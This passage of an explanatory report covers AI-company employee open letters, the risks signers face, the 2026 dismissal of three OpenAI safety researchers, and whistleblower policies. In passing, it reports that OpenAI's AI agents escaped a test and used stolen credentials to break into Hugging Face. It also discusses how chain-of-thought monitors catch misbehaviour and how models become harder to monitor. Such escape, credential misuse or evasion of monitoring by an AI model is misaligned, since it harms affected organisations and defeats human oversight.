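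### What the numbers can show

The share of staff who signed the July letter varied widely between companies. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8 percent had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI operations. Everyone saw the same text, so its wording can't explain the fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, and its staff may also have already been more worried about the risks.

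Comparing February with July at the same two companies counts just as much against the idea that vague requests always do better. Signatures rose from 96 to 330 at OpenAI but fell from 691 to 191 at Google. The July figures are from the first day and the February figures from the fifth, so timing may explain some of the gap. But the July letter gained only 190 more signatures by early August. Even if all of them had come from Google, its count would have reached about 380, still far below February's.

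The letters' subjects and the employer's attitude explain the difference in signatures better than the precision of the demands does. Military contracts concern people throughout Google, where employees had a history of protesting them, while the automation of AI research matters most to the people who do that research. OpenAI helped write the July letter, but by the Monday when the February letter's signatures were counted, it had already signed the contract that letter urged it to refuse.

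The April letter to Pichai is another reason for doubt. It demanded more than the February letter, since refusing all classified work would rule out far more than two uses. It was at least as clear, and roughly as many Google employees still signed it. Broad complaints can attract similar numbers. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company's AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*), though Amazon has a far larger workforce.

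Timing helped the later letters. The February letter appeared while the Pentagon was still negotiating, so employees had a reason to sign right away. *Pacing the Frontier* came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz wrote that the breach had changed his view of whether to slow down. It may also have persuaded some July signatories who would not have signed in June.

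The 13 signatures on the Right to Warn letter are the least useful number in the comparison. Its organisers gathered a small group, mostly former employees, and published the letter with a complete list of signers, whereas the organisers of the two large letters of 2026 kept collecting signatures from current employees after publication. OpenAI was also much smaller in 2024. Nobody knows how many people would have signed the letter's four principles if a website had invited the whole industry to sign, with the chief executive of a frontier company at the top of the list.

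To measure how many signatures a letter loses by making a precise demand, an organiser would have to show two versions to similar groups of employees at the same company in the same week, one asking for the option to "pace" AI development and the other for the option to "stop" it.

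## What does an employee risk by signing?

There is no public record of a frontier AI company dismissing, suing or taking shares from anyone for signing one of these letters. But signers can't be sure in advance that they will be safe, and the fears of 2024 were based on documents that OpenAI actually used. A signer might lose equity already earned, a job, time and money in a legal dispute, a later job elsewhere, or the goodwill of colleagues. Current employees face all of these risks. Former employees have no job to lose, but their old contracts still bind them, and the company may decide when they can sell their shares.

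### Shares, jobs and contracts

Employees who leave a company normally lose their unvested shares, whatever their reason for leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and resigned in September because he feared where AI was heading. He had been there four months and needed six for his first shares to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He lost those shares because he resigned, not because he signed the letter. He still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

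In early 2024, the holding company's documents let OpenAI reduce even the vested equity of a dismissed employee to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", Vox found. A current employee who signed a critical letter therefore risked losing several years of past pay as well as their salary if a manager decided to fire them.

Former employees may hold shares that they can't sell until long after they leave. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until the company went public and a further waiting period passed. "So I'm just stuck," he said in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026). Under the 2023 rules he would have left with no equity, because no units vested in the first year, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ended a vesting restriction for new hires. With earlier vesting, new employees lose less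 if the company fires them, but more former employees hold shares they can't yet sell.

Shares can discourage criticism even when nobody threatens to take them. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that people with large stakes in a start-up's future profits push OpenAI and Anthropic towards making money, despite the structures meant to restrain them. A letter that slowed a company down might lower the value of its signers' shares. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Ho resisted this incentive within a day of leaving, when he told his former colleagues that the frontier labs were overvalued and that they should sell if they could.

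The legal risk of signing a text based on public facts is small, unless the signer is still bound by a non-disparagement agreement. An employee who adds an example from work takes a larger risk. Dismissal is worse for employees on an H-1B visa, the usual American work visa for specialists, because they generally have 60 days to find a new employer, change their immigration status or leave the country.

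### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known example of someone who risked money to be able to speak. When he resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause. The NZ Herald reported that he was prepared to forfeit all of his vested equity, worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME later put the figure at about $2 million. He had said the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, so if the lower figure is right, losing it would have left the family with around $300,000.

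Kokotajlo kept his equity. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg, and Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his. Retellings often omit this. In July 2026 the blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a podcast interview, still described him as walking away from $2 million. He did decide to give up the equity, which he stood to lose under his contract at the time, and that decision was as brave as if OpenAI had carried out the threat. But as evidence of how companies treat critics, the case shows a threat that OpenAI withdrew within weeks of Vox's report.

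Kokotajlo's case also doesn't show someone being punished for signing an open letter. He took his risk in April, when he refused to sign the exit papers. By the time the Right to Warn letter appeared on 4 June, OpenAI had promised in writing not to take away vested units. His remaining risks came from the company's control over tender offers and the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined.

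After Kokotajlo disclosed his refusal, members of the AI safety community discussed raising money to replace part of what he stood to lose, so that the next person would find it easier to refuse. One objected that the money would be better spent on a lawsuit, since a court would probably not let a company take back vested equity, and such a ruling would protect every former employee. Kokotajlo told them not to worry about his family. Agreeing to stay silent also carried a risk in this community, as one person argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a frontier company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety.

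### Why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI two months before the Right to Warn letter, which he did not sign. He and the company disagree about why.

Leopold Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo describing OpenAI's security as poor, and shared it with board members after a serious security incident. The company reprimanded him for going to the board. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it later looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He has also said he turned down equity worth about $1 million, which OpenAI offered him if he signed its exit papers.

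OpenAI gave the leak as its reason for firing Aschenbrenner. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. In August, the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* stated that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, but it cites an interview with Aschenbrenner, so it is not independent evidence for his account.

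Both accounts could be partly true. A company may sincerely object to a leak and also be more willing to act on it when the leaker has annoyed management. OpenAI's definition of proprietary information included strategies and forecasts, so an employee who discusses AI with outsiders can easily give the company a valid ground for dismissal. An employee who signs a critical letter is probably less at risk of being dismissed for signing than of having managers stop overlooking small breaches.

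In Mowshowitz's summary, Aschenbrenner's trouble begins with his refusal to sign an open letter, the November 2023 staff letter against the board. When nearly everyone signs, the missing names are conspicuous, and not signing can damage a person's standing with colleagues.

### What American law offers a signer

Most American employees work "at will". Under section 2922 of the California Labor Code, either side can end a job that has no fixed term, and the employer needs no good reason. The First Amendment does not protect signers from being fired by a private company, because it restrains only the government. A dismissed signer therefore has to show that the employer acted for a reason that some law forbids.

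The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is one such law, and it applies even to staff without a union. Section 7 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and section 8 forbids employers to punish them for it. A joint letter easily counts as acting together, so its protection depends on whether its subject is close enough to the signers' interests as employees.

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. Employees can therefore appeal to politicians as well as to their employer. But the Court added that an appeal could be too weakly linked to their interests as employees for the act to protect it. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, applied that limit to two nurses who had called a state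 hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. The Board held that the act did not protect them because they were concerned about the residents, not their own working conditions.

That distinction works against employees whose concern is public safety. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 has a good claim to protection, because its modest demands are largely about employees' contracts and retaliation against them. None of the signers seems to have mentioned this advantage. The SB 1047 employee statement has a weaker claim, because although the bill contained a whistleblower clause, the statement based its argument on the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, which is about as far from working conditions as the nurses' call, and perhaps further.

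Even a letter on the right subject can lose protection because of its tone. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty. A letter that criticises the company's products is therefore more likely to keep the act's protection if it connects the criticism to the employees' own conditions of work.

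The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that it also excludes managers who shape company policy. The July 2026 list that akrolsmir copied includes chief scientists, research managers and engineering managers. Job titles don't settle who is covered, but many of these people would probably fall outside the act. Federal labour law is therefore least likely to cover the senior employees whose names give a letter weight.

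California law may give more protection to employees who sign letters about legislation. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to ban employees' political activity or to control it through threats of dismissal. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's supreme court read this to cover support for a cause as well as a candidate. An employee in San Francisco who asked the governor to sign a bill could make a strong argument under these sections, which contain no exception for supervisors.

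These protections give a dismissed employee a legal claim but don't prevent the dismissal. Under the federal act, the employee must file a charge within six months and can usually hope for reinstatement and lost pay, with no punitive damages. The case may take years, and the employer will say it dismissed the employee for another reason.

### An expected-cost calculation

An expected cost is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If a signer has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 5 percent chance of losing all of it, the expected cost is $100,000. Every number in this example, including those in the table, is hypothetical.

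| Possible loss | Chance | Size of loss | Current employee | Former employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Job and unvested equity | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | None |
| Legal dispute | 1% | $300,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| A later job elsewhere | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $143,000 | $113,000 |

Vested equity makes up most of the expected loss, so a former employee risks almost as much as a current one. If a credible promise from the company cuts the chance of losing that equity to 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $53,000 for a current employee and $23,000 for a former one. OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 would have reduced the expected loss in a similar way, and by a larger proportion for former staff.

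The average loss understates the risk for someone whose wealth is mostly in one company. Suppose the same person has $400,000 besides the $2 million, and that each halving of their wealth would hurt them equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. Then facing the 5 percent risk is equivalent to having $2.4 million × (0.4 ÷ 2.4)^0.05, or about $2.194 million, for certain. This person would give up roughly $206,000 to avoid the risk, about twice the expected loss. Someone with $50 million elsewhere would pay little more than $100,000.

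Anonymity lowers the expected cost of signing. If an anonymous signer has a one in ten chance of being identified, and the company can punish only people it has identified, the current employee's expected cost falls from $143,000 to $14,300. The chance of being identified depends on the employer. akrolsmir's copy of the July list gives each anonymous signer's employer, and a few are the only signer from a small company, such as Imbue. A manager there would have few people to suspect, while an anonymous signer at Google is one of a huge staff.

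Adding signers lowers each person's risk if the company intends to make an example of only a few. Suppose it will fire two signers at random, and each will lose $1 million. With ten signers, each has a 20 percent chance of being fired and an expected loss of $200,000. The expected loss falls to $20,000 with 100 signers and $2,000 with 1,000. In practice the company would not choose at random, and the organisers or the best-known critics would face more risk than the thousandth signer.

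If the company would punish every signer or none, extra names don't make any one signer less likely to be singled out, but they make punishment more disruptive for the company. OpenAI could have dismissed a handful of critics in June 2024 without much disruption. Punishing the signers of the July 2026 letter the same way would have meant dismissing 330 employees, including its chief scientist, over a letter that the company itself endorsed.

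The protection of signing with many others is weakest for the first people to sign, since they can't know how many will follow. Organisers can deal with this by withholding the names until enough people have signed.

### What anonymity costs a letter

Readers can't ask an anonymous signer what they saw, judge their expertise or find out whether they have a grudge. Readers also have to trust that the organisers checked that the person exists and works where the list says.

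How much anonymous signatures damage a letter's credibility depends on who else signed by name, and the damage is greatest where employees have the most reason to stay anonymous. If a sceptical reader ignores the anonymous entries, the July 2026 letter still has 867 names, including Anthropic's chief executive. The Right to Warn letter has seven, none of them a current OpenAI employee, so its main evidence about what people inside OpenAI thought in June 2024 came from people nobody could question.

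Hidden names fit a claim that staff are afraid to speak, but they do much less to support claims about a company's technology.

### What has happened to signers

At least three of the seven named signers of the Right to Warn letter were working at frontier AI companies two years later. akrolsmir's July 2026 list shows Neel Nanda as a staff research scientist at Google, and Daniel Ziegler and William Saunders at Anthropic. By then, Saunders had criticized OpenAI's security in Senate testimony and written to Newsom opposing its position on SB 1047. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI. Todor Markov, who accused Altman of lying to employees, is also listed at Anthropic.

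So public criticism of OpenAI did not shut these people out of the industry. The Harvard Law Review article notes that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent, which means that joining a blacklist would make it harder for a company to hire. But Anthropic is OpenAI's rival, and Ziegler and Saunders were both experienced researchers, so their careers are little evidence of whether OpenAI would take back a critic, or of how a recruiter or a junior engineer would fare. Nanda's case is even weaker evidence, because he had signed without any complaint about his own employer.

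The SB 1047 employee statement is a better test of the risk, since 37 of its signers worked for companies that opposed the bill. No dismissal, demotion or lawsuit over a signature on it has become public. Any of the 37 whom Google, OpenAI or Meta fired for signing would have had a strong news story and possibly a claim under California's political activity rules, so a wave of dismissals would be hard to hide. Chris Olah and Jan Leike, who also signed, still held prominent posts at Anthropic in 2026, though Anthropic had leaned towards supporting the bill and had no reason to object to their signing.

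Milder penalties would leave no such trace. A signer who misses a promotion or stops hearing about launches may never learn why. Joshua Achiam predicted in 2024 that product teams would start to exclude safety researchers in this way. Some signers withheld their names, so outsiders cannot track what happened to them. People who settle a dispute may also agree not to discuss it. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence against open, large-scale punishment, but not against lesser penalties.

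Achiam himself later took a similar risk. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit, subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode, where two signers of *Not for Private Gain* worked. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. When the subpoenas drew wide attention that October, Achiam objected in public, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He was still at OpenAI the following July. The subpoenas are the closest thing on record to legal action against people connected with one of these letters.

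The dismissals on record were over alleged leaks. OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. It also accused three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Having a thousand co-signers does not protect an employee from that accusation, because each person must answer it individually.

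## What did three dismissed OpenAI researchers ask for in October 2026?

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors in the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let staff work openly with outside safety organisations under clear rules. They published these requests on 8 October 2026, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with the requests but disputed the researchers' account of why they had lost their jobs.

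All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the breach for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was also trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang managed safety programmes and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

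### The dismissals

OpenAI had promised outsiders more access shortly before it dismissed the three researchers. On 12 September, Sam Altman wrote that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an external auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, complained that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

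A company can want evaluators to have information and still care who gives it to them, just as a bank that admits auditors may discipline a clerk who sends them files without permission. Much therefore depends on whether the researchers had permission, and OpenAI has said little that would help settle this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first statement, which said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

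Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email.

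Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered these accusations and some rumours in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a September story in the news site The Information about less monitorable model designs, and said the story had undermined their own work. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed, worked with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to the letter, Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. The letter said that when she opened a sensitive email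 by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department and her message to the executive would both have left records. OpenAI could confirm or deny that those records exist without revealing anything about its models. Korbak's case is much harder to judge from outside, because it depends on what the company's norms allowed during an unprecedented investigation.

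### OpenAI's reply

On 7 October, the day before the three posted their letter, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI sent staff a memo about it. The leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The leader also praised the three researchers' contributions to AI safety.

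OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust" and saying they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was part of the complaint, which would fit what Korbak says he was told. But OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had violated or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

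A more specific account came out later in the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly looked through the three researchers' own phones and seen that they had set Signal to delete their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The same article mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about leaks that autumn.

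Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Many people who handle sensitive matters use them by habit, and OpenAI had invited Redwood to look at its records. But the messages' deletion also removed the record that could have cleared the three researchers, and a company can fairly object to staff discussing its work with outsiders in messages that nobody can check later. If the researchers did pass on model designs, the Right to Warn principles would probably not have protected them. William Saunders interpreted those principles as allowing employees to reveal trade secrets only through a formal reporting process or after that process had failed.

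The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Outsiders still don't know what the three did share, whether a written rule forbade it at the time, or whether colleagues did the same and kept their jobs. If many safety researchers talked to Redwood on Signal and OpenAI dismissed only three, its stated reason for the dismissals would look much weaker, even if the three had broken a rule.

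### Outside auditors

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed outside auditors. They also asked it not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing what evaluators may see. Outsiders could check much of this if OpenAI announced which organisation it had let in, when the work began and what the auditors could examine, and if the organisation confirmed it.

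"Employee-like access" is harder to define. An auditor might have a badge, a desk and an OpenAI account but, presumably like many employees, no access to a model's training records. The six days that METR and Redwood had in the summer are a useful baseline, since they called the investigation "brief" in their own report. Another short visit after another breach would not be the "ongoing" access that the three understood Altman to have promised. Letting auditors stay between incidents and choose what to examine would come much closer.

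OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, which restated its promise without fulfilling it. At the end of the month, members of Congress were still asking the company to hold back its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

### Models that people can monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. This monitoring fails if the text stops reflecting how the model reaches its decisions, or if a new design moves the reasoning into internal calculations that nobody can read. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately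 trending in a negative direction".

The three asked OpenAI and other frontier companies not to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers plant 100 misdeeds in a series of tasks and a monitor reading the model's reasoning catches 90. If the monitor catches only 80 with the next model, the company should not go ahead with that model until it has fixed the problem. Outsiders could check this if the company published results from the same test for every model.

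But OpenAI would choose the test, and could pick one on which its new model did well. The condition about relying on monitorability also leaves a loophole, because OpenAI could say that it now depends on other safeguards, such as tighter limits on what its agents can reach, and carry on with a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

OpenAI said it agreed with the aim and was investing significant resources in it. But Koch and his co-authors pointed out that the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its own white paper described as harder to monitor, two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable systems. OpenAI must have built the model before it received the letter, so the release shows that the company had been willing to do what the researchers wanted it to stop doing, but not that it ignored their request.

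At the end of October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face breach. A replay is an easier test than a new incident because the engineers already know what went wrong. Better monitors also meet only part of the request, since the next model's reasoning may be harder for any monitor to read.

### Rules for working with outsiders

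Finally, the researchers urged OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how they may work with external safety organisations. The first part required only a statement, and OpenAI more or less made one. In a memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, the research leader wrote of raising safety concerns and speaking out that "we have always encouraged that and always will". An outsider cannot tell much from this, because a company would write the same words whether or not they were true.

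Written rules would be far more useful. They could name the staff who may talk to evaluators, the documents that need approval, and the messaging apps people may use. OpenAI already had a published policy on raising concerns, but the three were asking about ordinary work, such as sending a draft to a colleague at METR. Had such rules existed in the summer, both sides could have cited them in October. The public statements that reporters quoted from OpenAI that month contained no such rules.

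OpenAI gave up little by agreeing with all this. Altman had already promised access for evaluators, and Pachocki had already spoken up for monitorability, so the researchers were mostly asking the company to act on what its own leaders had said. That made the requests hard to refuse, but it also means that OpenAI's "strong" agreement is almost no evidence of what it will do.

### Congress asks for answers

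Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals "outrageous" within days and said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. He was already in a dispute with the company. According to his office, he had told OpenAI in September that its "unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information we requested" was deeply concerning.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they wanted OpenAI to continue a pause in the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models as well. They gave the company until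 13 November to answer.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If the report is right, these employees were free to raise a concern internally, but doing so didn't help.

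Answers to the questions about the three researchers could settle much of the dispute, but House Democrats were in the minority and could not force OpenAI to respond. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power and had sent the company an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, but his inquiry concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks, not the treatment of staff.

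"Whistleblower" is also an awkward word for the three. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right. The researchers said they had been doing their jobs, and did not claim to have exposed wrongdoing. Whistleblower law offers little protection to someone whose employer later decides that a conversation was not part of their job.

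### Whether colleagues became afraid

The three researchers wrote their public letter after OpenAI dismissed them, so signing it was not the reason for their dismissal. According to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny, all three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing down AI development, which fits their suspicion that the company wanted to get rid of outspoken people. But by their own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so calling for a slower pace hardly made them unusual. Korbak and Balesni stood out more for their close contact with outside researchers. In this, their case resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's in 2024.

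Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The three had just lost their jobs and wanted to defend their reputations, and they could only learn about the mood inside OpenAI from people there.

Forlini reported that people inside OpenAI were still debating the dismissals a week later, which suggests that staff were uneasy but had not fallen silent. The memo of 7 October hints that some staff suspected OpenAI of dismissing people for raising concerns, since a manager would otherwise have had less reason to assure them that it doesn't. Neither the report nor the memo shows that anyone has kept quiet about a danger.

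This kind of fear could do harm even if it doesn't stop anyone from signing a letter. Suppose a researcher notices something odd in a model's reasoning and wonders whether METR has seen it in other companies' models. In August the researcher might have messaged METR and had an answer by evening, but in October they might wait a week for a manager's permission or decide the question isn't worth the risk. METR would be among the first to notice if OpenAI's staff contacted it less often, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

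## Have AI companies done what the Right to Warn letter asked?

AI companies have done only part of what the letter asked. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely given up contracts that forbid criticism, and most of the large AI companies offer some way to report a risk anonymously. But none is known to routinely pass such reports to an independent expert body, and none appears to have published a promise not to punish employees who make confidential information public.

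OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that anyone can read. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the fullest account is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compiled it from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. A survey answer is weaker evidence than a policy, because an employee can't easily hold a company to what it told an outside organization.

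| Company | Policy and date | Contracts that ban criticism | Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Open criticism | No punishment for publishing confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy, 12 January 2026 | Mostly dropped; mutual agreements remain | Anonymous line run by Compliance; no independent body | Covers internal debate and reports to authorities | Not found; leaks count as misconduct |
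| Anthropic | RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, 24 March 2026 | Dropped, according to the company | Anonymous line on outside software; reports go to a company officer | Covers reports to regulators and outside safety bodies | Not found |
| Google DeepMind | No DeepMind policy found; Google Code of Conduct, date not found | Clauses limit only public disclosure (survey) | Anonymous reporting (survey); no independent body found | Covers reports to regulators (survey) | Survey answer only |
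| Meta | Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, not public, date not found | Still enforces one | AI channel in development; reports would go to executives | Not found | Not found |
| xAI | Not found | Not found | Anonymous reports to managers, lawyers or HR (survey) | Covers reports to regulators (survey) | Not found |

### Contracts that forbid criticism

OpenAI began releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements twelve days before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the company's reversal over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity to media coverage.

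The releases were uneven. One former employee, quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, wrote that OpenAI had freed them from the promises not to criticise the company or poach its staff, but had freed some others from the entire agreement. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it no longer had non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements, where the company and a current or former employee each promise not to criticise the other. That exception falls short of what the letter asked, because a researcher who accepts a mutual agreement can no more criticise the company than one who signed the old exit papers, though they presumably face less pressure to sign.

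Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 a co-founder wrote that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had come to think this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. It had never tied them to vested equity, so employees who refused to sign stood to lose severance pay but not equity they had already earned. It also promised not to enforce old agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

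The co-founder added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. A former employee replied that their agreement had clearly forbidden them to mention that it existed. Anthropic then said it was not denying that it had used confidential agreements, and released that person from theirs completely. The company started removing the terms three days before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have prompted that decision either, though the publicity that summer may have helped to reveal it.

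Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir *Careless People* or disparaging the company, according to the Future of Life Institute. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The letter's first principle protects only criticism about AI risks, so Meta could accept it and still pursue most of its case against her. But a researcher who leaves Meta and wants to criticise its AI work can't be sure the company's lawyers would treat criticism about AI risks differently.

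The first principle also covers vested equity. The policy OpenAI (2026) adopted in January forbids retaliation. Its examples of retaliation are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and isolation, but not shutting a critic out of a tender offer. Outside the European Union, the policy covers only people who currently work for OpenAI or provide services to it, so it would not help a former employee who wants to sell shares.

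### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts, according to a Washington Post report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They said that the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. They also said that the agreements made workers waive their right to whistleblower compensation, which they considered a breach of federal law. The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful case, so workers who have waived the award have less reason to risk reporting.

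According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The exception for government agencies in its exit agreement gives this some support. But the insiders complained that the agreements seemed to require permission first, and an exception deep in a long contract is little use to someone who believes they must ask the company before using it.

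A few months later OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version, the company told staff to "feel free to raise issues of concern without fear of reprisal" (OpenAI, 2024). The current version is much more explicit that staff may go to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. This deals with the substance of the complaint about access to regulators. It also satisfies part of the letter, but the complaint and the bad publicity are at least as likely as the letter to have caused the change.

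### Who receives a report

Suppose the engineer with the worrying pathogen test now uses the Integrity Line, OpenAI's anonymous hotline, which predates the letter. The report goes to the Compliance team, which manages the line and can ask the engineer questions through it without learning their name. The company promises that it can't see any metadata that would identify the sender.

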